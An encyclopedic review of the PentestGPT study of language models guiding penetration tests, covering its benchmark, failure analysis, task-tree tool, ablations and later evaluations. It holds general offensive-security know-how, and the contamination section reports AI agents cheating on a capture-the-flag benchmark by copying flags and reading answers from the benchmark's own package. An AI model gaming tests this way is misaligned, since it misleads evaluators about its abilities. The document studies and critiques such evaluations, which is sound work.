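# PentestGPT: The 2024 Study of Language Models in Penetration Testing

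## How the study measured language models at penetration testing

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a research paper on how well large language models can guide a penetration test and how far they can automate it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Gelei Deng and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore were joint first authors, with eight co-authors from Singapore, Australia, Austria and the company Alias Robotics. They posted a preprint in August 2023 and presented the finished paper a year later at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic conference on computer security, where they won a Distinguished Artifact Award for the code and data behind it. The team first measured plain models, used through an ordinary chat interface, and then designed an open-source tool,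 also called PentestGPT, around the faults they found. They released the tool with the paper.

A penetration test usually has five phases. In reconnaissance, the tester gathers information about the target. Scanning shows which of the target's services respond over the network, and in vulnerability assessment, the tester works out which of those services might have a flaw. In exploitation, the tester uses a flaw to get in. In post-exploitation, the tester finds out how far the new access reaches, for instance whether an ordinary user account can lead to administrator control, and writes the report.

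Programs have long handled parts of penetration testing, such as scanning. Deng and colleagues give three reasons why the whole process had been hard to automate: a tester needs a deep understanding of vulnerabilities, a plan, and command of many specialised tools. Planning is probably the hardest of these to put into software. Experienced testers first survey everything the target exposes, then investigate whatever looks promising, and return to the survey if that fails. Knowing when to switch between the two comes mostly from experience.

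### Thirteen machines and 182 steps

Deng and colleagues wanted to give credit for intermediate steps, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether the final break-in worked. They took their targets from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms that publish deliberately vulnerable computers for people to practise on. A tester solves one of these machines by rooting it, which means gaining full administrator control. The researchers chose 13 machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard) that together contain every kind of flaw on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications.

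Practice machines come with walkthroughs, which are written step-by-step solutions. The researchers divided each walkthrough into sub-tasks. A sub-task is either a step, such as network discovery or password cracking, from the testing guide of the US standards institute NIST, or an operation that exploits a single type of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. This gave 182 sub-tasks of 26 types. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs. The researchers adjusted the list of sub-tasks to match, because some machines have more than one valid solution. In a later preprint, Deng and colleagues group the types under reconnaissance, exploitation, privilege escalation (turning limited access into fuller access) and general techniques such as reading source code.

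The easy machines have 77 sub-tasks in total, the medium ones 71 and the hard ones 34. An easy machine averages 11 sub-tasks, a medium one about 18 and a hard one 17. Hard machines therefore don't require more sub-tasks than medium ones. They are harder because the individual sub-tasks are harder, and because some services look vulnerable but can't be exploited.

The advantage of scoring by sub-task over pass-or-fail scoring is clearest on the two hard machines. No model solved either one, so all three would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. GPT-4 completed 10 of the 34 sub-tasks, and the other two models completed 5 each.

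The measure also has distortions. Every sub-task counts the same, so a routine port scan (a check of which network services respond) counts as much as the exploit that opens the machine. The sub-tasks also come in order. Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, who built a later benchmark on the same plan, report in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) that Deng and colleagues stopped scoring a machine at the first sub-task a model failed. If that is right, the score shows how far a model got, but not whether it could have managed the later steps with some help past the obstacle. Isozaki and colleagues changed this by giving the model the answer when it failed a step and continuing to score.

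The benchmark also has no harmless machines, so it cannot measure how often a model would report a weakness in a secure system. *PENTESTGPT* (2023), the first preprint by Deng, Liu and colleagues, defends the omission at more length, arguing that testers look into plenty of harmless services anyway and that the aim was to find real vulnerabilities. This is reasonable for a practice machine, where everyone knows that a way in exists, but a company that pays for a test doesn't know that, and false alarms cost it money. The preprint adds that the three certified testers who checked the difficulty ratings included some of its own authors, so that part of the validation was less independent than it might sound.

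### The tester as the model's hands

The chatbots in the study could only read and write text, so a human tester had to act on their suggestions. The tester gave the model the details of the target and asked what to do. The tester then carried out what the model proposed, copied the resulting text back into the chat, and wrote a short summary of anything graphical. The model proposed the next step, and this continued until it solved the machine or got stuck.

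Deng and colleagues required the testers who carried out the models' instructions to hold the Offensive Security Certified Professional qualification, so that they would understand each instruction precisely. The testers were to carry out every command unaltered, even when they could see a clear mistake in it, and report the result without comment. The researchers also told the models not to use all-in-one vulnerability scanners, which would have done much of the testing for them.

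The testers used their own expertise under two exceptions. When a model gave instructions for an outdated version of a tool, they judged whether the instructions would once have worked and, if so, adjusted them until the tool ran. When a tool had only a graphical interface, they operated it using their expert knowledge and described each action to the model, repeating the step if the model objected. Both exceptions favour the models, but Deng and colleagues don't report how often either was used, so nobody outside the team can say how much they helped. The first exception also makes the count of failures depend on the testers' judgment, because they fixed commands they thought an older version would have accepted and recorded those they thought no version would accept as the model's errors.

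Isozaki and colleagues ran into these gaps when they tried to follow the protocol. They found the extent of human involvement "not clearly defined" and no stated rule for when a model had failed a step, so they had to set their own limits, such as five attempts per step. They also reviewed a demonstration in which Deng used the finished tool on a HackTheBox machine called Jarvis. By their account, Deng worked out unaided that a firewall was causing a failure, chose which part of the terminal output to give the tool, and wrote and ran a script that was not in the tool's instructions. The demonstration was not a scored trial, so it is not evidence that the study's testers broke their rules, but it shows how easily a skilled user can contribute without meaning to.

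### What the plain models managed

The three models were public chatbots of 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both through ChatGPT, and Google's Bard.

| Model | Easy machines solved (of 7) | Medium (of 4) | Hard (of 2) | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95 (52%) |
| Bard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 (23%) |

GPT-4 solved 5 of the 13 machines, and the share of sub-tasks it completed fell from 71% on easy machines to 42% on medium and 29% on hard ones. The paper's first finding is that language models can complete a whole test on a simple target but struggle with harder ones. This is a fair description of GPT-4 but somewhat overstates the ability of GPT-3.5, which solved only one easy machine. Deng and colleagues cite Falafel as an example of a machine that none of the three models solved. The standard automated tool cannot exploit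 its database flaw.

Their second finding is that the models use testing tools efficiently, recognise common vulnerabilities and can spot flaws by reading source code. The figures for the ten most common types of sub-task best support the claim about tools. Each model completed 9 of the 12 port scans, which involve setting up the scanner, reading its output and deciding what to look at next. GPT-4 also did well at constructing shells, the small programs that give a tester a command line on the target (8 of 11, against 4 for Bard and 3 for GPT-3.5), and at searching files for useful information (7 of 11, against 1 for each of the other two models).

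The claim about source code is much harder to reconcile with the results. GPT-4 completed 5 of 18 code-analysis sub-tasks, its lowest rate among the ten types, and the other models completed 4 each. The scoring may have lowered these rates if models that got stuck early never reached the code they were supposed to analyse, and it would have favoured port scanning, which comes first. Even allowing for that, the results don't show that the models are good at code analysis.

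Deng and colleagues also searched the recorded trials for needless operations, meaning those that appear in no walkthrough. The most common was brute force, or guessing passwords by mass trial, with 235 attempts. Next came 81 attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities, 51 at SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and 37 at command injection, which does the same with operating-system commands. The models suggested brute force for practically any service with a login. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from incident reports in the training data, since many real break-ins involve guessed passwords, but they did not test this. GPT-4, the strongest model, made 92 of the brute-force attempts, more than either of the others. Calling these operations needless relies on hindsight, since brute force is one of the benchmark's own 26 types of sub-task and a human tester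 who hasn't read the solution will try some of these things too.

### Why the trials failed

The study's best-known result is Deng and colleagues' breakdown of the causes of failure, shown below. The bottom row adds up their figures.

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session context lost | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
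| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not craft a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |
| Sum | 107 | 75 | 103 | 285 |

Context loss, the top row, is a model's failure to use earlier findings as a long test goes on. For example, a scan might turn up a username early in the test, but when the tester reaches a login page two hours later, the model proposes a next step as if the username had never appeared. The paper attributes this to the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest part drops out. The study's third finding is that models therefore struggle to link vulnerabilities across a long test. However, the paper is inconsistent about the size of GPT-4's window, giving it as 32,000 tokens in the description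 of the set-up and 8,000 in the discussion of failures. The difference matters because a single tool's output can run to thousands of tokens, and a few such outputs would fill the smaller window.

The fourth finding, fixation on the latest task, looks similar but can happen without the context window overflowing. The model may still have its earlier results in the window, yet it keeps investigating the most recent service long after a human tester would have moved on. The table has no separate row for fixation, which is presumably counted under "deadlock", a term the paper doesn't define. The fifth finding, invented commands, is unrelated to memory. A model often picks the right tool but gets its settings wrong, and occasionally it names a tool that doesn't exist.

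Deng and colleagues call context loss the primary cause of failure. It is the largest category, with 74 of the 285 causes, or 26%. The 285 causes come from 195 trials, so many trials must have had more than one, and they don't say which was decisive. (Five attempts by each of three models on 13 machines would make 195 trials. If that is where the number comes from, it includes the successful trials.) The ranking also depends on how the causes are grouped. Misread scan output and misread source code are both failures to understand text the model was given, and together they account for 77 causes, more than context loss.

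GPT-4's failures are the most informative because it was the only one of the three models that was much good at penetration testing. Context loss accounts for 18 of its 75 causes of failure, and failing to craft a working exploit accounts for 15. GPT-4 failed at exploits more often than either weaker model, probably because it more often reached the point of needing one. Together, false commands, misreadings and failed exploits, which are all errors of knowledge or skill, make up 47 of the 75 causes. Context loss is therefore the most common single cause, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it is the main reason language models fail at penetration testing. PentestGPT, the tool developed in the study, is built around a written task tree meant to cure context loss, which leaves most of those 47 causes unaddressed.

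### Had the models already seen the answers?

Walkthroughs of practice machines are widely available online, and language models train on internet text. A model that has memorised the solution to a machine can root it without any of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this concern and respond that they asked the models about each machine to make sure the models had no prior knowledge of it. They add that the benchmark consists of machines launched after 2021, too recent for the training data of OpenAI's models.

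The date is wrong for at least one machine. Falafel, a target named in the paper, came out in February 2018, according to Hack Liberty's *Falafel Writeup*. Carrier, the machine used to illustrate how the tool works, also predates 2021, since the paper's reference for it is a forum thread from September 2018. Public solutions for machines of that generation were easy to find well before 2021. For example, Joker, another hard HackTheBox machine, though not named in the paper as a target, was released on 19 May 2017, according to Hack The Box's *Joker* (2017). Security Ninja (2020) published a full solution to it in March 2020 in *Hack the Box (HTB) machines walkthrough series*.

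Asking the models whether they know a machine is also a weak safeguard, because a chatbot can fail to recognise the name and still reproduce the right steps once it sees the scan results. The researchers' tests on recent machines still active on HackTheBox are a better safeguard. The platform allows public write-ups only for retired machines, as Security Ninja notes, so a model is much less likely to have read the solutions. But those tests used PentestGPT, so they do not support the scores of the plain models.

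Later work on capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) makes it easier to judge how much memorisation could matter. In these contests, solving a challenge reveals a hidden string, the flag. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran the same AI agents on a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on five live contests with previously unseen challenges. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. The two sets seem roughly comparable in difficulty, but the available ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues call their evidence for contamination suggestive rather than conclusive.

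In a separate experiment, the researchers told agents to rely on their own reasoning and not use prior knowledge of the challenge. Successes on the old collection fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. This too is suggestive at best, because the instruction may also discourage a model from using legitimate general knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also report 71 cases of cheating by an agent with a web search tool. The agent copied the flag from an outside source 63 times and looked up a published solution 8 times. In one run, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it. Lee and colleagues explicitly distinguish looking up answers during the test from memorising them during training. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a different account in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, which Gelei Deng co-authored. They describe the cases as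 memorisation, with agents retrieving flags from their training data, and attribute the 29% drop to the removal of these cases.

None of this evidence comes from the 13 machines in the PentestGPT study, and Lee and colleagues tested newer models. It still makes it likely that the study's absolute scores are somewhat too high. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable, since the three models that Lee and colleagues compared came out in the same order on old and new challenges. The findings about failures should be more reliable still, because a model that had memorised a walkthrough would, if anything, lose context less often. Contamination can therefore hardly explain the 74 cases of context loss.

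## The task tree and the evidence that it helped

PentestGPT handles context loss by keeping a written outline of the whole test, which the model updates after every result. Deng and colleagues call this outline the Pentesting Task Tree. They define a task tree as a set of nodes and a function that gives each node its attributes. Every node has exactly one parent, except the root, which has none. An attribute is a name with a value, such as a status of completed, failed or to-do, and different nodes can have different attributes.

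The tree is plain text with numbered, nested entries. The paper's sample tree opens with a finished port scan that found three services, for file transfer, remote login and web pages. Each service has its own entry, with the tests tried on it and their results underneath. Attempts to guess the remote-login password have failed, and the web service still has tasks to do. Including this outline in the next prompt gives the model the remaining tasks, even if the original scan has dropped out of the conversation.

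The task tree is based on the attack tree, a diagram that security analysts use for planning. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal and the branches are possible ways of reaching it, so an analyst can draw one before touching the target. A task tree grows during the test and records what happened. It is written as text, so it can go straight into a prompt. However, Isozaki and colleagues note that the tool never converts the outline into a data structure such as a list, and they suspect that this leads to more invented tasks. The model has to reproduce the outline correctly at every update, which ordinary program code would do more reliably.

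### The three modules

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each with its own language-model session. Deng and colleagues took the idea from human testing teams, in which a director plans the test and testers carry out single jobs without needing an overview of the whole test.

The Reasoning Module keeps the tree, and it works in four steps:

1. It writes a first tree from the tester's description of the target, and later updates the tree with each new result.
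2. It checks that the update changed only end nodes (entries with nothing beneath them), because a single operation should affect only the lowest-level task. If anything higher up has changed, the model must correct the tree.
3. It lists the tasks that are open.
4. It picks the task that seems likeliest to lead to a break-in.

On the HackTheBox machine Carrier, for example, the open tasks after the first scans involved the web service and the remote-login service. The module chose the web service because web services are usually more vulnerable. The tree addresses context loss, and comparing all the open tasks addresses the models' fixation on the most recent task.

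The Generation Module is meant to reduce invented and faulty commands. It opens a new session for each task, which keeps the task's details out of the overall plan. It first expands the task into steps based on the available tools, then turns each step into an exact command or a description of what to click.

The Parsing Module condenses long inputs so they take up less of the context window. The tester labels each input as an instruction, tool output, a web page or source code, and the module has separate prompts for each type. Source code goes to GPT-4's code interpreter, a feature that lets the model run programs.

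The tester can also ask about the tree in a separate session and request a change to it. Deng and colleagues don't say whether the testers did this in the scored trials. This matters because a correction from a certified tester is expert help.

Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* that the PentestGPT system has no implemented function for the end-node check. When they ran the tool with Llama-3-8B and Gemini-1.5, it repeatedly rebuilt the tree from scratch and sent the tester back to scans already done, which the check should catch. GPT-4 did much better, completing 75.7% of the sub-tasks on their ten machines with PentestGPT's tree and 78.6% with a fixed tree that program code maintained. The original design therefore probably relied on GPT-4 to keep the tree in order, rather than on the verification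 described in the PentestGPT paper.

### Why not a longer context window?

Deng and colleagues rejected a bigger context window as the remedy for forgetting caused by overflow. They judged that even GPT-4's 32,000-token version could not hold a whole test, and that models might still fixate on recent text when everything did fit.

The second reason has held up better than the first. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), several of the original researchers concede that million-token context windows largely remove the need for summaries. But they also found that accuracy fell as the window filled, from 94% to 78% at 60% full and to 61% at 80% full, so a model can evidently lose track of a finding that is still in its window.

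The other alternative was a vector database, which stores pieces of text as lists of numbers and retrieves those most similar to a query. Deng and colleagues found that outputs from testing tools often differ only in small details, so the database tended to return the wrong ones. They considered it inadequate as a complete solution but left open adding one to PentestGPT later. They give no figures for either alternative, so their findings here are reports of experience rather than experimental results.

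The tree didn't stop the model from forgetting, either. According to Isozaki and colleagues, each module uses only the last five exchanges and the new input, so anything older survives only if the model has carried it forward in the tree or a summary. In one of their trials using PentestGPT's tree, GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model) failed the task because it obtained credentials for a remote-login service but had by then forgotten that the service existed.

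### Two services on Hackable II

The paper's best example of the tree in use is Hackable II, a practice machine from VulnHub. It has a file-transfer service that accepts uploads from anyone and a web service that displays the same files, and an attacker needs both to break in.

Plain GPT-4 started with the file service and found the upload weakness. It then examined the web service as a separate problem and never connected the two. PentestGPT looked at both services before going deeper into either, returned to the file service, and recognised that the files on it were the ones visible on the website. It told the tester to use the two together, and this gave the tester a first foothold. From there the test went on to an ordinary user's account and then to full control. The completed tree numbers 19 operations, including several dead ends. (The figure's caption names GPT-3.5 as the plain model,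 but its labels and the accompanying text name GPT-4. So does Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors.)

The task tree works as intended in this example. It keeps two branches in one outline, and a finding on one explains the other, but this is a single chosen run. The *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* (Deng, 2024), a guide to repeating the work, reports that two certified testers using PentestGPT solved Hackable II, the tool's showcase machine, in only 6 of 10 tests.

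The guide also contradicts itself about who can use the tool. Its main claim is that users can complete a test without outside expertise, but it also lists the need for proficient knowledge of penetration testing as a reason the results are hard to reproduce. The 6 successes in 10 come from experts, so they don't support the claim about novices.

### How large was the gain?

The abstract reports a 228.6% increase in task completion over GPT-3.5. This figure compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with plain GPT-3.5, so it reflects both PentestGPT's design and a much better model. The counts for all four systems allow a fairer comparison.

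| System | Easy sub-tasks (of 77) | Medium (of 71) | Hard (of 34) | Total (of 182) | Machines solved (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 42 | 1 |
| PentestGPT on GPT-3.5 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 52 | 27 | 8 | 87 | 5 |
| PentestGPT on GPT-4 | 69 | 57 | 12 | 138 | 8 |

Without PentestGPT's design, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raises the number of completed sub-tasks from 42 to 87. Adding the design to GPT-4 raises it to 138, a gain of 58.6%. Deng and colleagues report this figure in their introduction, next to the larger one, but not in the abstract. On GPT-3.5, the design adds only 8 sub-tasks, or 19%.

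The 58.6% gain is measured against 87 sub-tasks completed by plain GPT-4, but the paper's earlier results list 95, which would make the gain about 45%. Deng and colleagues don't explain the difference of 8 sub-tasks, which is as large as the whole improvement on GPT-3.5. They give a single total for each system and no spread across repeated runs, so the GPT-3.5 improvement could easily be noise. The GPT-4 improvement is much too large for that to be likely.

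The extra sub-tasks came mostly from the medium machines, where the count rose from 27 to 57. A better record of the test ought to help most on these machines, because they have the longest solutions but don't demand the specialised skill of the hard ones. GPT-3.5's small gain also fits this explanation. Deng and colleagues attribute its poor performance to a lack of knowledge about penetration testing, and an outline of open tasks is of little use to a model that can't carry them out.

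The tree may not have caused the improvement on GPT-4, since PentestGPT also had carefully written prompts and the code interpreter, either of which might have helped. A larger context window is a less likely explanation. The paper gives two sizes for plain GPT-4's window, but in the guide Deng describes the ChatGPT version used in the study as the 32,000-token one, the same size as PentestGPT's.

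### Removing one module at a time

Deng and colleagues tried to separate the contributions by switching off each module in turn, always with GPT-4 as the model.

| Version | Sub-tasks completed (of 182) | Machines solved (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PentestGPT | 138 | 8 |
| Without Parsing | 115 | 6 |
| Without Generation | 100 | 5 |
| Without Reasoning | 74 | 4 |

The PentestGPT paper calls the loss from removing Parsing slight, which understates a drop of 23 sub-tasks and two machines. It explains that a 32,000-token window is usually big enough for the raw outputs.

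The version without the Reasoning Module, and so without the tree, did worst. It completed 74 sub-tasks, fewer than the 87 that GPT-4 completed with no modules at all, which suggests that the remaining modules did harm. Deng and colleagues explain that the Generation Module kept adding long lists of steps to the conversation, which buried the earlier findings, and that its prompts did not suit a system with no Reasoning Module. The 64 sub-tasks lost by removing Reasoning therefore reflect both the loss of the tree's benefit and the harm the other modules did without it. The test shows that those two modules are no use by themselves, but it doesn't isolate how much the tree helped.

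The version without Generation is better evidence of the tree's effect, since it kept the tree. It completed 100 sub-tasks, 13 more than plain GPT-4 by one count and 5 more by the other, and solved the same number of machines as plain GPT-4. That is a small gain, given that the tree was supposed to fix the main cause of failure. It may understate the tree's value, because the session that kept the tree also had to write the detailed instructions. Still, most of PentestGPT's advantage seems to come from combining the tree with a separate session for each task.

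None of these versions tests whether the record needs to be a tree. Testing that would mean replacing the tree with a running summary or a flat list and keeping the rest of the system the same. Isozaki and colleagues did something similar with the model Llama 3.1 on two practice machines. Ordinary PentestGPT completed 9 of 21 sub-tasks. Adding a running summary of the whole test raised this to 11, and replacing the tree with a structured to-do list raised it to 12. When they also let the model look things up in an online hacking reference, it completed 14. They ran each version only once, so differences of one or two sub-tasks mean very little, and they say they aren't certain that a good system needs a structured task list.

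### Ten active machines and an old contest

Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT outside their benchmark. They made five attempts at each target and counted the target as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. They didn't run plain GPT-4 on the same targets, so these trials indicate what the tool could do but not whether its design helped.

The first set was ten machines then active on HackTheBox, five easy and five medium. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many were solved. The count is four in the introduction and five (four easy and one medium) in the discussion of the trials. The table marks five machines as solved but has a six in its bottom row. Mayoral-Vilches repeats the table, including the six, and then writes of "three easy and five medium" successes, which would make eight. Five is almost certainly right because it matches the results for the individual machines.

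PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of its 50 attempts, 15 of them on easy machines. The only medium machine it solved was Agile, in two of five attempts. Its success closely tracked the number of HackTheBox users who had already solved a machine. The five machines it solved each had more than 4,300 solvers, while the four medium machines it failed to solve each had fewer than 2,300. The only exception was Topology, an easy machine with 4,500 solvers that PentestGPT never solved.

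GPT-4 usage cost $131.50 in total. The paper reports an average of $21.90 per target, which is the total divided by six. Dividing by the five machines solved gives $26.30. Mayoral-Vilches describes the cost as markedly lower than hiring human testers, but it doesn't include the time of the person who had to carry out the tool's instructions in all 50 attempts.

The second trial used picoMini, a capture-the-flag contest that Carnegie Mellon University ran with the group redpwn. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT solved 9 of the 21 challenges and placed 24th among 248 teams. They give its score as 1,500 points in the introduction but 1,400 in the detailed results, which matches the total for the nine solved challenges. They also write in the introduction that 4,200 points were available, but the listed challenges are worth 5,600.

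The ranking is less impressive than it sounds. PentestGPT can't have competed against those teams, because the contest took place in 2021, before GPT-4 existed. The researchers gave it challenges that were by then freely available for practice, allowed five attempts at each, and presumably compared its score with the old scoreboard. Solutions could also have been online by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4. PentestGPT succeeded in 26 of its 105 attempts and solved no challenge worth more than 250 points.

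### What the tool still could not do

PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved neither of the two hard machines, though it completed 12 of their 34 sub-tasks. Deng and colleagues observe that such targets often require a tester to modify an existing tool or script, and that PentestGPT's design adds nothing to a model's knowledge of vulnerabilities.

They found three other limits in the failed tests. The tool could not interpret images. It missed subtle clues, such as names on a website that might have helped a human tester guess a password. It also struggled to write working exploit code within a few attempts, especially code that operates at the level of a computer's basic instructions. The picoMini results fit this last limit. PentestGPT solved all three web challenges and four of the six in cryptography, but only one of the six that involved attacking compiled programs and none of the four in reverse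 engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

Like the plain models, PentestGPT always tried to guess the password of a remote-login service before looking for vulnerabilities. The tree could record that the guesses had failed, but it contained no estimate of how hard or promising each task was, a gap that Deng and colleagues identified in their 2026 paper.

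## The open-source release and what later tests found

Anyone may use, change or resell PentestGPT under the MIT licence. Deng and colleagues counted more than 6,500 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in the tool's first 12 months. Star History's *GreyDGL/PentestGPT* gives 12,600 for April 2026, and the software directory dev.co gives 14,100 for June, along with 2,500 forks (copies made by other developers). These numbers show wide interest but don't measure how many people test systems with the tool. On an earlier version of the repository's front page, Deng and colleagues called PentestGPT a research prototype and warned of third parties offering paid products under its name.

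Deng and colleagues report on the project's website that 5 of 142 artifacts received the Distinguished Artifact Award. The award is not a judgment of the paper's conclusions.

### Four systems called PentestGPT

The project has changed so much since 2024 that its name can now mean any of four systems.

| System | Date | Who runs the commands | How it keeps track of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT, now the "legacy" mode | 2023–24 | A person | A text outline that the model rewrites |
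| PentestGPT v1.0 | December 2025 | Claude Code or Codex | Fixed stages that pass on their findings |
| PentestGPT v2, or Excalibur | February 2026 | The agent | A search tree and database kept by program code |
| Supervisor-Executor agent | By July 2026 | The agent | A database and one task at a time |

PentestGPT v1.0 uses Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that run the tools and choose the next step without a person. In contest mode, it goes from reconnaissance to exploitation and then writes a walkthrough. In penetration-test mode, it looks for the target's assets and vulnerabilities and writes a report. The legacy mode still needs a person at every step, but now works with models from many companies and models that run locally.

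In December 2025, the month v1.0 came out, PentestGPT solved 90 of the 104 tasks (86.5%) in XBOW, a set of web-security challenges with hidden flags. Deng and colleagues now describe this as a historical research result and don't name the model PentestGPT used.

PentestGPT v2 comes from a February 2026 paper by several of the original researchers. The baseline they call "PentestGPT v1.0" is almost certainly the original design and not the December release, because they cite the 2024 paper for it, describe its text-based task tree, and report a score of no more than 54% on XBOW.

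*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth system. One model call, the Supervisor, picks a task, and another, the Executor, carries it out. Ordinary program code controls what enters the record.

### PentestGPT as the system to beat

Research on automated penetration testing grew quickly after the release. He et al. found 2 papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Many researchers needed a baseline for their new systems, and PentestGPT was convenient because it was open source and could run on different models.

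In October 2024, Isozaki and colleagues tested the original design on 152 tasks across 13 VulnHub machines. PentestGPT completed 52 tasks with GPT-4o and 65 with Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, but neither model completed any machine without failing a step. Llama did better even though it forgot more. The researchers suspect that forgetting made it more likely to change course, while GPT-4o kept returning to a task after they had told it the method didn't work. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they suggested early on that memory might not be the main problem.

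In September 2025, Nakano and colleagues replaced the model's own task tree in PentestGPT with a fixed one. They built it from 30 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the model could choose only from the next steps the tree allowed. On ten HackTheBox machines, the share of sub-tasks completed rose from 13.5% to 71.8% with the small model Llama-3-8B and from 16.5% to 72.8% with Gemini-1.5. GPT-4's score barely changed, and it solved five machines with either tree. But it needed 530 queries with the fixed tree, compared with 1,334 with PentestGPT's.

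The most lopsided comparison is from May 2026. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to attack seven services on the practice machine Metasploitable 2, ten times each. Their own agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84.29%) and PentestGPT in 13 (18.57%). However, they counted a PentestGPT run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions, although the tool depends on a person to run every command. They don't say whether pasting in a command's output counted as an intervention. Their agent also had a database of 3,253 valid modules for Metasploit, an attack toolkit that works against all seven services, and used the database to correct module names the model had invented.

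By contrast, Lovelace and colleagues found that the original design, running on the openly available model Kimi K2.5, solved the same machine in all five trials. Their model was newer, and their test was easier because breaking in through any service counted as success. The difference shows how much PentestGPT's score depends on the model and the rules of the test.

A rival team's test of a baseline is weak evidence because the team has tuned its own system to the task and may run the older one with default settings, or on a model it was never written for. Isozaki and colleagues had to change PentestGPT's prompts before Llama gave usable answers. Nakano and colleagues ended an attempt after three unhelpful replies in a row, which puts a tool with prompts written for GPT-4 at a disadvantage. These problems make the size of the rivals' lead uncertain, but they don't show that the rivals' systems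 were worse than reported.

### Did the design outlast the models it was built for?

The fixed tree helped weak models enormously but barely helped GPT-4. PentestGPT's own tree may have had the same limitation to a lesser degree, giving the models of 2023 help that better models would not need.

The February 2026 paper is the most direct test of this. Its authors reviewed 28 systems and ran five of them: the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise. They used three benchmarks, namely XBOW, the 13 machines from the 2024 study, and GOAD, a simulated company network with five hosts. They then coded 200 failures by cause. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the original PentestGPT went from 5 to 7 of the 13 machines, and the gaps between the designs shrank. (The 5 is itself lower than the 8 that the 2024 paper reports with the older GPT-4. The human testers' help in the 2024 trials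 may be part of the difference.)

The original design fares worse against a bare shell loop, in which the model runs commands, reads the output and reacts. The loop has no task tree or separate sessions, and the oldest text drops out as the context window fills. The figures below are for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

| System | XBOW tasks solved | Machines rooted (of 13) | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5) |
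|---|---|---|---|
| Bare shell loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Original PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| PentestAgent | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |

In 2024, PentestGPT's design raised the number of machines GPT-4 completed from 5 to 8. With GPT-5.2, it made no measurable difference. Shell access may explain part of the change, since the bare loop could run commands itself, while plain GPT-4 needed a person to run them. Even so, the design was not a lasting improvement, because a simple loop can now match it.

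### Missing tools and poor planning

The 2026 paper divides failures into two kinds. Some come from missing tools or inadequate prompts, and ordinary engineering can fix them. The rest are failures of planning and memory, which persist however good the tools are. For example, an agent commits to a path too early, keeps scanning when it already knows enough to attack, or loses a finding midway through a long chain. The researchers attribute all of these planning and memory failures to agents' inability to judge how hard a task is while they are doing it. An agent can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30, so it has no good reason to leave it.

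PentestGPT v2 has a remedy for each kind. For missing tools, it has fixed interfaces to 38 security programs and a searchable library of documentation. For poor planning, it gives every path a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a service that merely exists to 1.0 for a working login. C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the success rate on the path so far. H is the least reliable term because the model has to guess it. In a pilot with GPT-4o, the guesses were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked paths fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the formula uses them only to compare paths.

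The agent gathers more information when a path's score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. For scores in between, the model chooses which to do. The agent abandons a path if its score is still above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it if it finds new credentials. Program code maintains the tree, and a separate database stores the hosts, services and passwords found so far.

By the printed formula, a path with three straight failures passes the 0.8 threshold for abandonment only if the context window is about two-thirds full, even with the weakest evidence and the longest estimate. The memory system is supposed to start condensing text at 40%, so the agent should seldom abandon a path after only three failures. The researchers nevertheless report an average of 4.2 abandoned paths per machine.

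### What v2 achieved

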